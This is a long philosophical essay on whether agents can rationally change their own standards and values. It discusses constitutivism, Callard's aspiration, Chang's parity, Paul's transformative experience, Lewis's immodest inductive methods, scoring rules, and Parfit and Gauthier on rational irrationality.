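Suppose the debater's daughter will die unless the debater has an operation that will leave the debater alive but permanently unable to form intentions. She intends to save her daughter, and she believes she will succeed only if she now intends to have the operation. Means-end coherence then requires her to intend to have it or give up her goal of saving her daughter. If she has the operation, she will have followed a standard that then no longer applies to her. She would also meet Velleman's standard, since a parent's sacrifice is easy to understand.

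Some constitutivists accept this. Michael Smith holds that the function of an agent is to realise her desires, and that a perfectly functioning agent would have desires that dispose her to act in roughly moral ways. Because moral action can require self-sacrifice, his theory implies that people sometimes should not remain agents. He does not think this counts against his theory, and it need not, because the standards of agency can allow someone to stop being an agent, just as the rules of chess allow a player to resign. Korsgaard may find it harder to allow such cases, because she thinks agents are committed to holding themselves together in all circumstances. But that commitment goes beyond the general argument and needs its own defence.

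Even the first claim depends on what we mean by an agent. The debater will never choose anything again after the operation, but the woman who lies on Tuesdays still has her memories, her plans and her friend. If Korsgaard's definition excludes her, then she survived the change as a person but not as an agent, and she may be glad she changed.

### Millgram's doubts about a single list

Other philosophers would list different unchangeable standards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Candace Vogler thinks that nearly all actions must consist of steps towards an end, as chopping nuts is a step towards making a salad. She concludes that someone can be thoroughly vicious without being irrational. Katsafanas, who draws on Friedrich Nietzsche, argues that every action also aims at meeting challenges.

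The American philosopher Elijah Millgram doubts that any such list is correct. He suggests that "action" may be like "game", since Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that games share only overlapping similarities and no single common feature. If actions are like this, then even people who cannot avoid acting need not share any particular aim. Walden points out that the failure of past definitions does not prove that actions have no common feature, since philosophers may still find a better definition.

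Millgram's other argument compares action with computer programming. Programmers invented structured ways of writing programs for their advantages, and it would be silly to argue about which style all programs must have by their nature. Organised action may also be an achievement, and people might invent new ways to control what they do.

Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, describes humans as surviving by specialising. They learn the standards and methods of deliberation that suit one way of life, and often have to replace them when they move to another. He imagines a German philosophy professor in the 1930s who takes his old supervisor's advice to ignore outlandish rumours and keep politics out of his career. The professor then loses his post because he is Jewish. His supervisor tells him that things are bound to get better, but there are now rumours about what happens to Jews after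 their arrest. The policies that gave the professor's life its unity have become dangerous, and he has no plan for replacing them because he could not have foreseen any of this.

The example is a serious problem for theories that identify a person with her long-term policies, such as Michael Bratman's, which is Millgram's main target. It is less of a problem for Korsgaard and Velleman, because the professor still has to take the means to escape and presumably still wants to understand what he is doing. Walden also argues that Millgram has himself identified a constitutive feature of human agency, the ability to reprogram oneself. A person could use this ability to get rid of it, but only once.

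### Could agents change agency together?

Walden thinks agency does have a nature, but that people never finish settling what it is. He compares it to art. An artist has to do something new, but the result is not art if no possible audience could recognise it as art. Each new work therefore adds to a long argument about what art is. People likewise invent new ways to live by modifying old ones, and they depend on others to recognise the result. Someone who inks comics needs a writer, and a professor of French needs students and colleagues who treat her as one. Even a religious hermit has to do things, such as praying, that an onlooker could in principle recognise as a hermit's.

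If Walden is right, nobody can fix the list of standards in advance, because people can always challenge a principle by trying to live without it. But they cannot opt out of the argument. Someone who did not care at all whether anyone could recognise her way of life might not succeed in adopting one. Walden hopes to derive a morality of mutual recognition from this, but he only sketches how.

Samuel also thinks agency depends on mutual recognition, but for a different reason. If all of a person's duties come from the need to stay unified as an agent, then her duties to other people seem to be duties to herself. Someone who breaks a promise to himself to smile at strangers has not wronged the strangers. Samuel thinks we can avoid this problem if people are agents only through their relations with other agents.

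Slavery is a hard case for both views. Many of John Woolman's neighbours refused to recognise enslaved people as having any say in how others treated them, but enslaved people were still agents. Samuel could reply that enslaved people recognised one another, and Walden that it is enough if others could recognise them. But if possible recognition is enough, one person might change what it is to be an agent long before anyone around her agreed.

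For the most part, though, Walden expects such changes to be collective. In *One and the Same Reason* (2011), he argues that human beings create the nature of agency through what they all do. In *Practical Reason Not as Such* (2018), he explains how shared practices can shape a person's reasoning in ways that she cannot alter by choice. He compares these practices to grammar. An English speaker can decide what to say, but she cannot change the grammar by choice, because it changes slowly as many people use the language. Similarly, a man who grows up in an honour culture sees an insult as something he has to answer. If he alone ignores it, his neighbours will think him a coward. If enough people stop answering insults with duels, an insult will no longer have the same meaning for anyone. This collective change is a form of mindshaping.

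On Walden's view, people could together change some standards of agency, but not the standards of reasoning. He distinguishes practices such as duelling from practical reason itself. In his 2011 work he also separates the standards of human agency, which depend on how people live and act together, from the standards of reasoning, which bind every rational creature. One standard of reasoning is that if a judgment looks wrong from another perspective, this is some reason to revise it.

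Means-end coherence is harder to classify. If a whole community wanted to replace it, its members would have to work out another way of making decisions and then take the steps needed to teach it, so they would rely on means-end coherence until they had finished. They could perhaps get rid of it this way, just as the debater could have the operation to save her daughter. But if Dreier is right, they would then no longer be agents of any kind.

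## The view that agents can reason their way to new values

Even if means-end coherence binds every agent, the debater is free to stop loving victory. Practice or the company of honest friends might make her love truth for its own sake. But a drug might do that too, and she would like to change for a reason. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can acquire a final value for a reason, because it is hard to see where the reason could come from.

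### The dilemma of self-creation

*The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson's argument against moral responsibility. Suppose a woman sets out to acquire a new value. If the value follows from ones she already has, she is only working out what she was committed to. If it does not follow, she has no reason to acquire it, and it comes to her by accident or through somebody else's influence. Either way, she has not given herself a new value for a reason.

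Suppose classical music bores the debater, but she has a friend who plays the viola and she would like to love string quartets. If she goes to concerts to have more to talk about with her friend, listening is a means to a friendship she already valued. If she once despised this music as pretentious, losing her contempt would be a real change. But the music's benefit to the friendship does not explain that change, since she could have kept her contempt and given up the friend. If she kept the friend because friendship mattered more to her, she chose on the basis of her old values. If she had no basis in her values for choosing, she acted on a whim and was lucky if it turned out well.

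Thinking harder about her values does not obviously help the debater. She might decide that anyone who cares about beauty in novels ought to care about it in music. She could sincerely accept this and still be bored by music, because valuing something involves feelings as well as judgments. As Callard points out, judging that one ought to feel something does not even tend to produce the feeling. If she then trained herself to live up to her judgment, her love of music would be a consequence of her love of novels. We could ask how she came to love novels, and the same dilemma would arise. If we keep going back, we reach a small child who was in no position to create anything.

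Neurath's sailors, who repair their boat at sea, seem to face the same problem, since they have only the old boat to stand on. Callard replies that the image doesn't require the boat to keep its shape. The sailors could slowly turn a rowing boat into a warship without going ashore. This leaves unexplained how people who have known only rowing boats could have a reason to build a warship.

### Aspiration

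Callard, a philosopher, thinks the dilemma leaves out a common case, in which someone partly appreciates a value and tries to appreciate it better. She calls this aspiration.

Suppose that during one dull concert a slow passage holds the debater's attention for a minute. She senses something in it but can't say what. She signs up for a class, works for the teacher's praise, arranges to meet her friend at the concert hall so that she won't go to a film instead, and pinches herself to stay awake. A woman who loved quartets would not need to pinch herself. The pinching counts as a response to the music only because it is a step towards listening without needing to be pinched.

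If someone asks the debater why she goes, she can mention the teacher's praise or the chocolate she has promised herself afterwards. These reasons appeal to her as she is now, but if they were her only reasons, she would be just as happy to have the chocolate and skip the concert. She believes she is after something more, which she expects to understand only when she has learned to hear it. Callard calls a reason of this kind *proleptic*. Part of it motivates the person now, and the rest will be fully clear only to the person she is becoming.

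Strawson's dilemma depends on the assumption that if the old and new values are connected, the old ones must justify the new. Callard argues the reverse, that the debater's present efforts succeed or fail by the standards of the music lover she is trying to become. On her view, the change is not arbitrary because of this connection, and the value is still new because it does not derive from anything the debater valued before.

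Callard contrasts this with Joseph Raz's comparison between embracing a goal and making a promise. A father who promises his son fireworks may then owe him fireworks, even if he should not have promised. On this model, the earlier self binds the later one. But if we ask why the father made the promise, he must either cite something he already valued or admit he had no reason. The debater looks up to her future self and tries to live up to her, rather than making a promise on her behalf.

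Callard distinguishes what causes an action from what justifies it, so her account does not require the future to cause the present. The debater's inkling causes her to join the class, while the appreciation she will have later makes joining a good idea. Similarly, a student's half-understanding of a proof causes her to write down the next line, but whether the line is right depends on the whole proof.

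Perhaps the standard is then the value of the music, not the debater's future self. Callard replies that we can see pinching as guided by that value only if we relate it to the full appreciation it leads to. This is a fair point about how to interpret the debater, but whether her effort is justified must still depend largely on the value itself. Suppose she had sensed something deep in a cult's teachings and, after a year of effort, become a devoted member. Her later self would approve of every step, as victims of successful indoctrination often do. If that approval were enough, joining the cult would have been justified. Callard describes aspiration as learning, and people can learn to see a value only if there is one to see. Her account therefore fits most easily with a value-based theory of reasons. A desire-based theorist would have to explain why the later self understands more, rather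 than merely wanting something else.

Aspirants also depend on other people in an unusual way. A patient knows she wants to get well and can leave the medicine to her doctor, but the debater cannot leave the appreciation of music to her teacher, because appreciating it is what she is trying to do. She relies on the teacher's judgment at first, then gradually less.

Learning to love truth could go the same way. Perhaps the debater once felt relieved when a friend proved her wrong, because she no longer had a bad position to defend. She does not yet love truth, but she has an inkling of what people see in it. She practises conceding, but awkwardly, partly thinking about how open-minded she is being. Callard would expect this. When someone who is trying to become kind hurts somebody, she tends to worry about her own progress when she should be thinking about the person she hurt.

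Strawson could still ask where the inkling came from. Callard accepts that outside events often start the process. A man who develops a passion for cooking may first notice good food because he happens to live in Osaka, where there is so much of it. But plenty of people enjoy the restaurants there without developing that passion, and he differs from them in large part because of his years of effort. That seems enough to make the change partly his own work. Aspiration can therefore explain a new final value, as long as the first inkling was a response to that value and not to something the person already cared about.

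Many dramatic changes would not pass this test. Callard discusses the philosopher Jean Hampton's example of a man who gave up investment banking to go to clown school. He had wanted to be a clown since he was a teenager, but his parents had talked him out of it, so he changed careers to express a value he already had.

### Choosing an end for the sake of having one

People sometimes have to choose their ends before they have any idea what those ends might be. In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) describes a teenager called Kate who has no idea what to do with her life but wants to do something. She decides on surgery and goes to medical school, and in time she cares about surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her teenage goal of finding a career a *maieutic* end, after the Greek word for midwifery. A person achieves a maieutic end by coming to have other ends.

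Schmidtz argues that a person's reason for choosing an end can differ from her later reason for pursuing it, so surgery need not be only a means for Kate, even if she chose it in order to have a career. He says that he may have nurtured his love of writing partly because good things happen to academics who love to write. If he still wants to write after he retires, he will not be doing it for his career. Kate, similarly, no longer has the goal of finding a career, because she has found one. By contrast, if she had become a surgeon only for prestige, she would lose her reason to operate once she stopped caring about prestige.

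Kate's wider goal of having something to live for may never go away, and a critic could say that she pursues everything else as a means to it. Schmidtz answers by imagining that Kate's husband dies. If she had been devoted to him only to have someone to live for, she should now look for a replacement. She can't, because she was devoted to him in particular.

Schmidtz's distinction helps explain how the debater could start out loving winning and come to love truth. If she looks for her mistakes only because her coach says this wins tournaments, the search is at first just a means. But she may become absorbed in it and carry on after her last tournament, when it can no longer help her win. Truth would then be a final value for her.

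Schmidtz also considers whether the process must rest on some end that a person never had reason to adopt. Most people begin with a biological drive to survive. Because the drive weakens in people who find nothing to live for, it gives those who have it a reason to look for further ends. Once they have those ends, they have a reason to survive that does not depend on the drive. He compares the drive to a launching pad, which is meant to be left behind. If he is right, a desire that came from natural selection can lead people to values that give them reason to keep that desire.

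Law would have satisfied Kate's wish for a career equally well, so her love of surgery is a new final value and not just a form of that wish. But this also means that the wish gave her no reason to choose surgery over law. Schmidtz suggests comparing possible ends by how much they would give a person to live for, whether she could become good at them, and whether they would be hard enough to stay interesting. Kate also plays jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so it is unlikely to give her a sense of competence. When such comparisons do not determine which end to choose, Schmidtz thinks it is rational to pick one and hope to grow into it.

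So Kate's reasoning explains why she took up some career, but she came to love surgery largely because she grew into her work. The account shows that a value adopted for the sake of an old one need not keep depending on it. Unlike an aspirant, though, Kate did not choose surgery because she had begun to see what was good about it. Schmidtz's tests are also mostly about what will hold a person's interest. Winning debates might pass all of them, so they would not by themselves give the debater a reason to prefer truth.

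### Commitment when the options are on a par

Kate's reasons might have favoured neither surgery nor law. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that in some such cases a person can create a further reason by committing herself. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, discusses someone who could become either a lawyer, with financial security, or a philosopher, with intellectual excitement. She argues that the two careers may be neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good:

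1. Law is neither better nor worse for this person than philosophy.
2. Law with a slightly higher salary is better than law.
3. Law with the higher salary is still not better than philosophy.
4. If law and philosophy were equally good, anything better than law would also be better than philosophy, and step 3 would be false.
5. So law is not better than philosophy, worse than it or equally good.

Chang says the two careers are *on a par*, meaning that they are in the same neighbourhood of value overall but good in very different ways.

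A sceptic could say that one career is better but the person doesn't know which. Chang replies with an example in which ignorance seems less likely. Someone tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream improves the pie, but she still does not find it tastier than the sorbet. She is the authority on how they taste to her now, so she is probably not overlooking a fact. This makes parity plausible for desserts. The argument is less secure for careers, because people can be wrong about which would be better for them. Chang thinks they can sometimes be sure enough for practical purposes.

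Chang calls reasons that do not come from a person's own will *given* reasons. When a person's given reasons for becoming a philosopher or a lawyer are on a par, she can commit herself to some feature of one option, such as the excitement of philosophy. Her commitment makes that feature a *will-based* reason, and she may then have most reason to become a philosopher. She could instead drift into law because it was easiest. Chang does not think drifting would be irrational, but it would not create a will-based reason.

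A person can make a commitment of this kind without anyone else knowing about it, so it is not a promise. *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (Chang, 2013) gives the example of a woman in an on-and-off relationship with a man called Harry. Once she commits to him, she may have a new, special reason to give him one of her kidneys. She might have been equally rational not to commit.

Chang holds that the will can create reasons only within the limits that given reasons set. In *Transformative Choices* (2015), she mentions G. A. Cohen's example of a mafioso who supposedly gives himself a reason to shoot an enemy in the kneecaps by deciding to do it. On her view, his decision gives him no such reason, because there are strong given reasons against the shooting. This answers the worry about the mafioso, but the power to create reasons remains puzzling. Chang allows that a person can undo a commitment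 at any moment if she can no longer stand behind it, and a reason that depends so entirely on her will may not help her much when her will is weak.

In the career example, commitment produces a new reason but not a new final value. The philosopher already thought intellectual excitement was good, and she has now given it more weight. Michael Bratman holds that people can settle such choices by adopting policies. Callard similarly responds that someone who already cares about two things and opts for one is developing a side of herself that was already there. The same may be true of love, even though Harry's needs come to matter in a way they did not before. Chang denies that a commitment is at bottom a desire, an emotion or a way of valuing something, so the woman could have a new reason to help Harry before she has any new feeling for him.

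If competing and inquiring are on a par for the debater, she can give herself more reason to pursue inquiry by committing to it, though she may still have to learn to love it.

### Values nobody can sample in advance

A person who aspires or commits to something has to start before she knows how it will turn out. L. A. Paul argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) that this is a serious problem for anyone who makes a major decision by imagining the result. Her main example is someone who has never had a child and tries to decide whether to have one by asking what it would be like.

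Paul calls an experience *epistemically* transformative if a person cannot know what it is like without having it. She compares parenthood to a case imagined by the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which Mary has lived all her life in a black-and-white room and cannot know what it is like to see red until she leaves. An experience is *personally* transformative if it changes what someone cares about. Paul thinks having a child can be both.

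The usual rule for choosing under uncertainty is to multiply each possible outcome's value by its probability, add up the results for each option, and take the option with the highest total. If an outcome's value depends on what it will be like, and the person choosing cannot know that, she has no number to put into the sum. She also cannot foresee which values she will end up with, and even if she could, she would still have to decide how to weigh her present values against her future ones. Someone who stays childless because she imagines she would hate parenthood is in the same position. In a passage that Rushton quotes in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Paul rejects only this way of deciding, not the possibility of rationally having a child. A person might instead choose parenthood to discover what it is like.

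Chang replies that people know more about such outcomes than Paul allows. They can ask parents who resemble them, and much of parenthood involves things they have done before, such as living in a family. They know that it is better than being boiled in oil. How an experience feels is also only part of its value. This is true, but a rough idea of an option's value helps only when the options differ greatly. Knowing that parenthood is better than being boiled in oil does not help someone choose between having a child and a happy life without one. And parents who say they are glad they had children may be judging by values that parenthood has changed.

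Aspiration is a better reply to Paul's argument when a person can change gradually. The debater can take a class without first putting a value on a lifetime of loving quartets. She can go for a month, notice whether she hears more than she did, and stop if she doesn't. Someone learning to love truth can be just as cautious. A prospective parent has less room for caution, because looking after a nephew for a weekend is a poor sample of parenthood and nobody can try having a child for a month. Paul's argument is therefore strongest for decisions that people cannot make in small steps or reverse.

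### Choosing without a standard

Some people might hope to escape the dilemma of self-creation simply by choosing their values. In his lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who asked his advice during the German occupation of France. The student wanted to join the Free French forces in England, but his mother lived only for him. Sartre thought no moral doctrine could settle the question, and told the student he was free and had to choose.

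The philosopher Charles Taylor objected to this view in *What Is Human Agency?* (1977). He argued that the student faces a dilemma only because his mother and his country both have a claim on him before he chooses. If his choice gave them their claims, he could end the dilemma by declaring that his mother had none. Taylor added that someone who chooses without any standard is not evaluating anything, because he cannot see one option as better or more worthy than the other and just picks one.

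Sartre's lecture contains material for a partial reply. The student had considered trusting his feelings, and Sartre asked how he could know the strength of his love for his mother before acting on it. By staying with her, he would help settle how strong it was. A choice might therefore determine how much a value weighs in someone's life, even if it cannot create the value. Chang's view is similarly modest, because she holds that people commit themselves only where there are already good reasons on both sides. Taylor's objection defeats the idea that all of a person's values could come from her choices, but not this narrower idea.

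The objection does not count against aspiration either. The debater at the concert has a standard, although she only partly grasps it and needs her teacher to correct her. Taylor himself thought people can re-examine even their deepest values by trying to put into words something they sense only dimly, and that finding better words can change what they sense.

### What a person cannot bring herself to will

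The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that some limits on people's values come from what they already care about. In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), he discusses Martin Luther's supposed declaration that he could do no other. Luther was physically able to give in to the Church, but he could not bring himself to do it. Frankfurt called this constraint *volitional necessity*. In a later essay, he imagined a mother who decides, after careful thought, that it would be best to give up her child for adoption. When the moment comes, she finds she cannot go through with it, although she still believes it would be best.

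An addict may also be unable to do what he has decided to do. But an addict who hates his craving would like to be rid of it, whereas Luther would not have wanted to be a man who could give in. Frankfurt did not regard such constraints as defects. Schmidtz quotes his view that someone can consider what should matter to him only if his volitional nature is "in certain respects already fixed". A person who could will anything would have no basis for choosing. Being unable to act on one's principles can even be fortunate, as it was for Huckleberry Finn, who could not bring himself to betray Jim.

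Schmidtz replies that what is fixed when a person makes a choice need not stay fixed. Childhood gives people a starting point, which they outgrow as they become adults. Repeated choices also change character through habit. If the debater cannot yet bring herself to concede a point in public, she might be able to after a year of conceding points in private.

This reply works best for constraints that a person would like to lose. Suppose the debater could not bring herself to care less about her daughter. She could not train herself out of this, because she would have to be willing to begin, and the idea would horrify her. Such values may still change without her choosing it. Callard mentions couples who could not picture a future without children and who, after the sadness of infertility, came to enjoy the freedom of life without them. Others never do. Schmidtz thinks the widowed Kate could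 recover her wish to find a husband, but only with time.

Volitional necessity therefore limits what a person can set out to become, given what she cares about now. This does not mean that she must keep any particular value for life. The constraints also vary from person to person, whereas the standards of agency are supposed to be the same for everyone. If Luther had learned to give in, he would have been a very different man, but he would still have been an agent.

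## Whether a rational standard can recommend its own replacement

The debater has to reason by some rule to decide whether a rule of reasoning is any good. Like Neurath's sailors, she can usually rely on one rule while she examines another. But she can also apply a rule to itself, by asking which rule she should have if this one is correct. The answer may be the same rule or a rival. If it is a rival, the rule she would be giving up seems to give her a reason to replace it.

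### The Tortoise and the ravens

She can act on such a reason only if she can take up the new rule. Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) suggests that an argument cannot give a person every rule she might need. In the dialogue, the Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. It has not yet accepted that the two sides are equal to each other, and it challenges Achilles to force it to accept this.

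Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept a further premise, that if the first two claims are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts this but still does not draw the conclusion, so Achilles adds another premise, that if all three claims are true, the conclusion must be true. Months later he has written down about a thousand premises, and the Tortoise still has not drawn the conclusion. It needs to infer the conclusion from the premises, and it can accept another premise without doing so.

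In the 1970s the philosopher Saul Kripke developed this into an argument about whether people can choose their logic. Fairbank and Hlobil (2025) present his example in *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*. A man believes that all ravens are black, and someone shows him a closed box with a raven inside. He cannot tell whether this raven is black, because he has never been able to infer a particular case from a general statement. A friend he trusts tells him that every general statement implies each of its instances. He believes her, but he still can't answer, because her rule is itself a general statement. To apply it to the statement about ravens, he would already have to be able to make the kind of inference he cannot make, and then he would not need the rule.

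Hearing the rule might simply cause the man to see the connection. Kripke's defenders ask how this would differ from seeing it after a pill or a blow to the head. In *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, Boghossian and Wright (2024) argue that Kripke's argument rests on assumptions people can resist, but they defend a similar conclusion for many basic principles of logic. One doubtful assumption is that a person must reason from a rule as a premise before she can start following it. Beginners at chess, for example, often pick up rules through practice and correction.

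Even if Kripke is right, his argument covers only a few very basic rules. The debater can decide to look for objections that nobody has raised, because she already knows how to apply a general rule to a particular case. The argument is also about starting to use a rule, so it does not show that someone who already has a basic rule could never find a reason to stop using it.

### Methods that rate themselves best

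In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), David Lewis asked how someone could choose a method for forming beliefs from evidence. She wants the most accurate method, but she needs a method to estimate how accurate each one is. Lewis compares her to a shopper in a world where every consumer magazine also ranks the consumer magazines. The shopper would need to know which magazine to read before she could use its rankings to choose one.

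Lewis says that a method *recommends* another if, by the first method's own estimates, no rival is more accurate than the second. A method is *immodest* if it recommends itself. Lewis concludes that nobody can stably trust a method that is not immodest. If a magazine rated a competitor as a best buy and itself as unacceptable, a reader who trusted it completely would have to switch. Immodesty alone is no reason to trust a method, since a fortune-teller who asked her crystal ball whether crystal-gazing is reliable might see the answer "Yes".

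He applied this condition to a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had described. Each method adds some imaginary observations to the real ones, spread evenly over the possible kinds of thing, and takes its probabilities from the proportions in the combined sample. The number of imaginary observations, λ, measures the method's caution. Suppose the balls in an urn are black or white and the first one drawn is black. With λ = 2, the imaginary sample has one ball of each colour, so the probability that another ball is black is two thirds, compared with 1 when λ = 0.

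Lewis proved that, by Carnap's measure of accuracy, exactly one of these methods is immodest on any given sample, so immodesty seemed to settle which one to use. But when the sample is empty, or all of one kind, the immodest method is λ = 0, and anyone using it would be certain about every ball in the urn after seeing just one. Lewis thought this plainly unreasonable and suggested reconsidering, among other things, how to measure accuracy. Stephen Spielman then proposed ignoring how well a method would do in circumstances the evidence has already ruled out. With this change, every method in the family is immodest.

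A simpler example shows how much depends on the measure. A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Suppose the debater has a credence of 0.7 that a new tax is working. She can score any credence by its distance from the truth, which is 1 if the tax is working and 0 if it isn't. Under one scoring rule the penalty is the square of this distance, and under another it is the distance itself.

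She doesn't know whether the tax is working, so she calculates her expected penalty using her own credence of 0.7. Under squared error, the expected penalty for a credence of 0.7 is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. For 0.9 it is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. The expected penalty for any credence *x* is 0.21 + (*x* − 0.7)², which is lowest at 0.7. Under absolute error, she expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for her present credence but only 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 for complete certainty.

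| Credence she could have | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If she cares about absolute error, then with a credence of 0.7 she therefore expects the smallest penalty from becoming certain, although she has learned nothing new about the tax. Once she is certain, she expects no penalty for staying certain, so her new credence passes Lewis's test, which the old one failed. Yet she has less reason to trust the new credence. If she then updates by the usual rules of probability, bad figures about the tax will never change her mind.

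Philosophers call a scoring rule *strictly proper* if anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability expects those credences to score better than any alternative. As Pérez Carballo explains in *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory*, this amounts to requiring credences to be immodest. Squared error is strictly proper, but absolute error is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* gives another odd result of absolute error. Suppose the debater knows that exactly one of three claims is true but not which. If she has a credence of one third in each, her total penalty will be 4/3. If she has a credence of zero in each, it will be 1, so she does better by rejecting all three claims even though she knows one is true.

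The encyclopedia also sketches an argument for strict propriety, adapted from the philosopher James Joyce. If the debater learned only that something had a 70 per cent chance of happening, her only rational credence in it would be 0.7. A good measure of accuracy should therefore not imply that another credence would be at least as good. One objection is that claims about ethics or mathematics may not have chances, so the argument may not cover every credence.

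I think the argument is also limited in what it could prove. It starts from a judgement about which credence is rational and rejects any measure that conflicts with that judgement. This is a sensible way to choose a measure, but a measure chosen this way cannot independently support the judgement.

### Can a person be rationally wrong about rationality?

Michael Titelbaum, in *Rationality’s Fixed Point*, argues that mistakes about what rationality requires are themselves failures of rationality. He starts from the widely held view that it is irrational to have an attitude while believing that rationality forbids it. Philosophers call this condition *akrasia*. The simplest version of his argument goes like this:

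1. Suppose that, given her evidence, rationality requires the debater to suspend judgement about the tax.
2. Suppose she believes that rationality forbids her to suspend judgement.
3. If she suspends judgement anyway, she is akratic.
4. If she does not, she breaks the requirement in step 1.
5. So she cannot hold this false belief without being irrational in some way.

Titelbaum extends the conclusion to other false beliefs about rationality, as long as a person could know the truth without relying on experience. But someone who has been misled about what Frank wrote on a napkin, and so wrongly thinks it is a requirement of rationality, need not have reasoned badly.

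If Titelbaum is right, the correct standards can never make it rational to believe in incorrect ones, however misleading the evidence. The debater could not learn from this which standards are correct, and people who hold the wrong ones could use the same argument to dismiss their critics.

Claire Field (2017), in *It's OK to Make Mistakes*, objects that people can rationally hold false beliefs about every other subject. Suppose a brilliant professor, who has nearly always been right before, persuades the debater that suspending judgement is irrational. Titelbaum has to explain why this testimony cannot justify the debater's belief. He suggests that everyone has a justification for the truth about rationality that no experience can outweigh. Field replies that he does not say where this justification comes from. Most recent defenders of justification without experience think that other considerations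 can defeat it. The explanation also cannot be that the requirements of rationality are obvious, because they may depend on subtle features of a person's situation.

Field admits that if we reject Titelbaum's conclusion, we have to accept that rationality sometimes makes inconsistent demands, that akrasia is sometimes rational, or that some requirements do not apply to everyone. Her objection still leaves his conclusion less secure than the short argument suggests. That argument shows that something is wrong with the debater's attitudes as a whole, but not that the debater's mistake was to trust the professor.

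### Theories that recommend believing something else

Evidence can favour a change of standard, but so can the usefulness of having a different one. Derek Parfit (1984) examined this possibility for the self-interest theory, on which the rational thing for each person to do is whatever will make her own life go best.

Parfit describes a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. She often works until she is exhausted and depressed, which is irrational according to the self-interest theory. But if she cared less about her books, her work would bore her and her life would be worse overall. The theory therefore implies that she should keep a desire that makes her act irrationally. If she could keep it only by giving up her belief in the theory, the theory would imply that she should try to believe something else, and so would be what Parfit calls *self-effacing*.

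He denies that this refutes the theory, because the theory gives people the aim of having good lives, and believing the theory is only a means to that aim. He supports this with a case from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house, hears him calling the police, and orders him to open the safe that holds his gold. The robber threatens to shoot the man's children one by one unless he gets the gold within five minutes, and the police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the man opens the safe, the robber may kill the whole family so that they cannot identify his car. If the man refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he is serious.

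The man drinks a drug that makes him briefly insane. "Go ahead," he tells the robber. "I love my children. So please kill them." Threats can no longer make him open the safe, and he is less likely to write down the number of the car, so the robber's best option is to leave. Parfit argues that, on any plausible theory, it was rational for the man to make himself irrational.

### Keeping promises and ignoring threats

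A further question is whether the man's insane behaviour is also rational. The philosopher David Gauthier thought that a rational disposition could make the acts it produces rational, and he hoped to use this idea to show that keeping one's agreements is rational.

Suppose two debaters agree to swap research notes. Preparing the notes takes each of them $10 worth of effort, and receiving the other's notes is worth $30. If both keep the agreement, each gains $20. If one takes the notes and gives nothing in return, she gains $30 and her partner loses $10. Whatever her partner does, she is $10 better off if she cheats.

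But other people can often tell what someone is like. Suppose honest partners always deal with an honest debater but refuse a cheat whenever they recognise her. If they recognise her half the time, she makes an average of $15 per partner, while an honest debater makes $20. Cheating earns more only if they recognise her less than a third of the time. Gauthier recommended *constrained maximisation*, which means keeping mutually beneficial agreements with people who are likely to keep them too, even when breaking one would earn more. He argued that since it is rational to become someone who does this, it is also rational to keep the agreement when the time comes.

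Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, tests this step with threats instead of promises. Two people are stuck on a desert island, and each can see what the other is disposed to do. One tries to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. The first then has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The second knows that he will die if he ignores this threat. Gauthier at first accepted that ignoring it would be rational, because acquiring the disposition had been rational.

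Gauthier later required that the person still have reason to think that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Parfit changes the story so that ignoring threats once saved the man's life. The disposition has then done him more good than harm, so Gauthier's revised view still implies that he should let himself be blown up rather than give up a coconut.

Gauthier could say instead that a disposition makes an act rational only if having that disposition at the time of the act is good for the person. This gives the right answer about the coconut, but it undermines his argument about promises. Being trustworthy helps a debater while she negotiates an agreement. Once she has her partner's notes and could secretly keep her own, she might do better to become untrustworthy for a few minutes.

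Gauthier also argued that the self-interest theory recommends replacing it with his view, since people who accept his view do better. Parfit reports the philosopher Shelly Kagan's reply that this recommendation is no evidence that Gauthier's view is true, whether or not the self-interest theory is true. If the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's view is false, because the two are incompatible. If the self-interest theory is false, it doesn't matter what it recommends believing.

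These objections seem to refute the general claim that an act is rational if a useful disposition produces it. They do not show that keeping promises is irrational. The debater might have a reason to hand over her notes because she gave her word, whether or not being trustworthy benefits her.

### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a case in which a person has to change by ordinary decision, without a drug like the one that instantly changed the man with the safe. A billionaire offers someone $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A machine will detect whether she has the intention, and if she does, the money will be in her bank account by morning. She can keep it without drinking the toxin. The rules forbid tricks such as hiring somebody to make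 her drink.

By tomorrow afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make her ill. She knows this tonight, so it is hard to see how she could sincerely intend to drink. Kavka concluded that people cannot form an intention just because having it would be useful. They must also see some reason to do what they intend.

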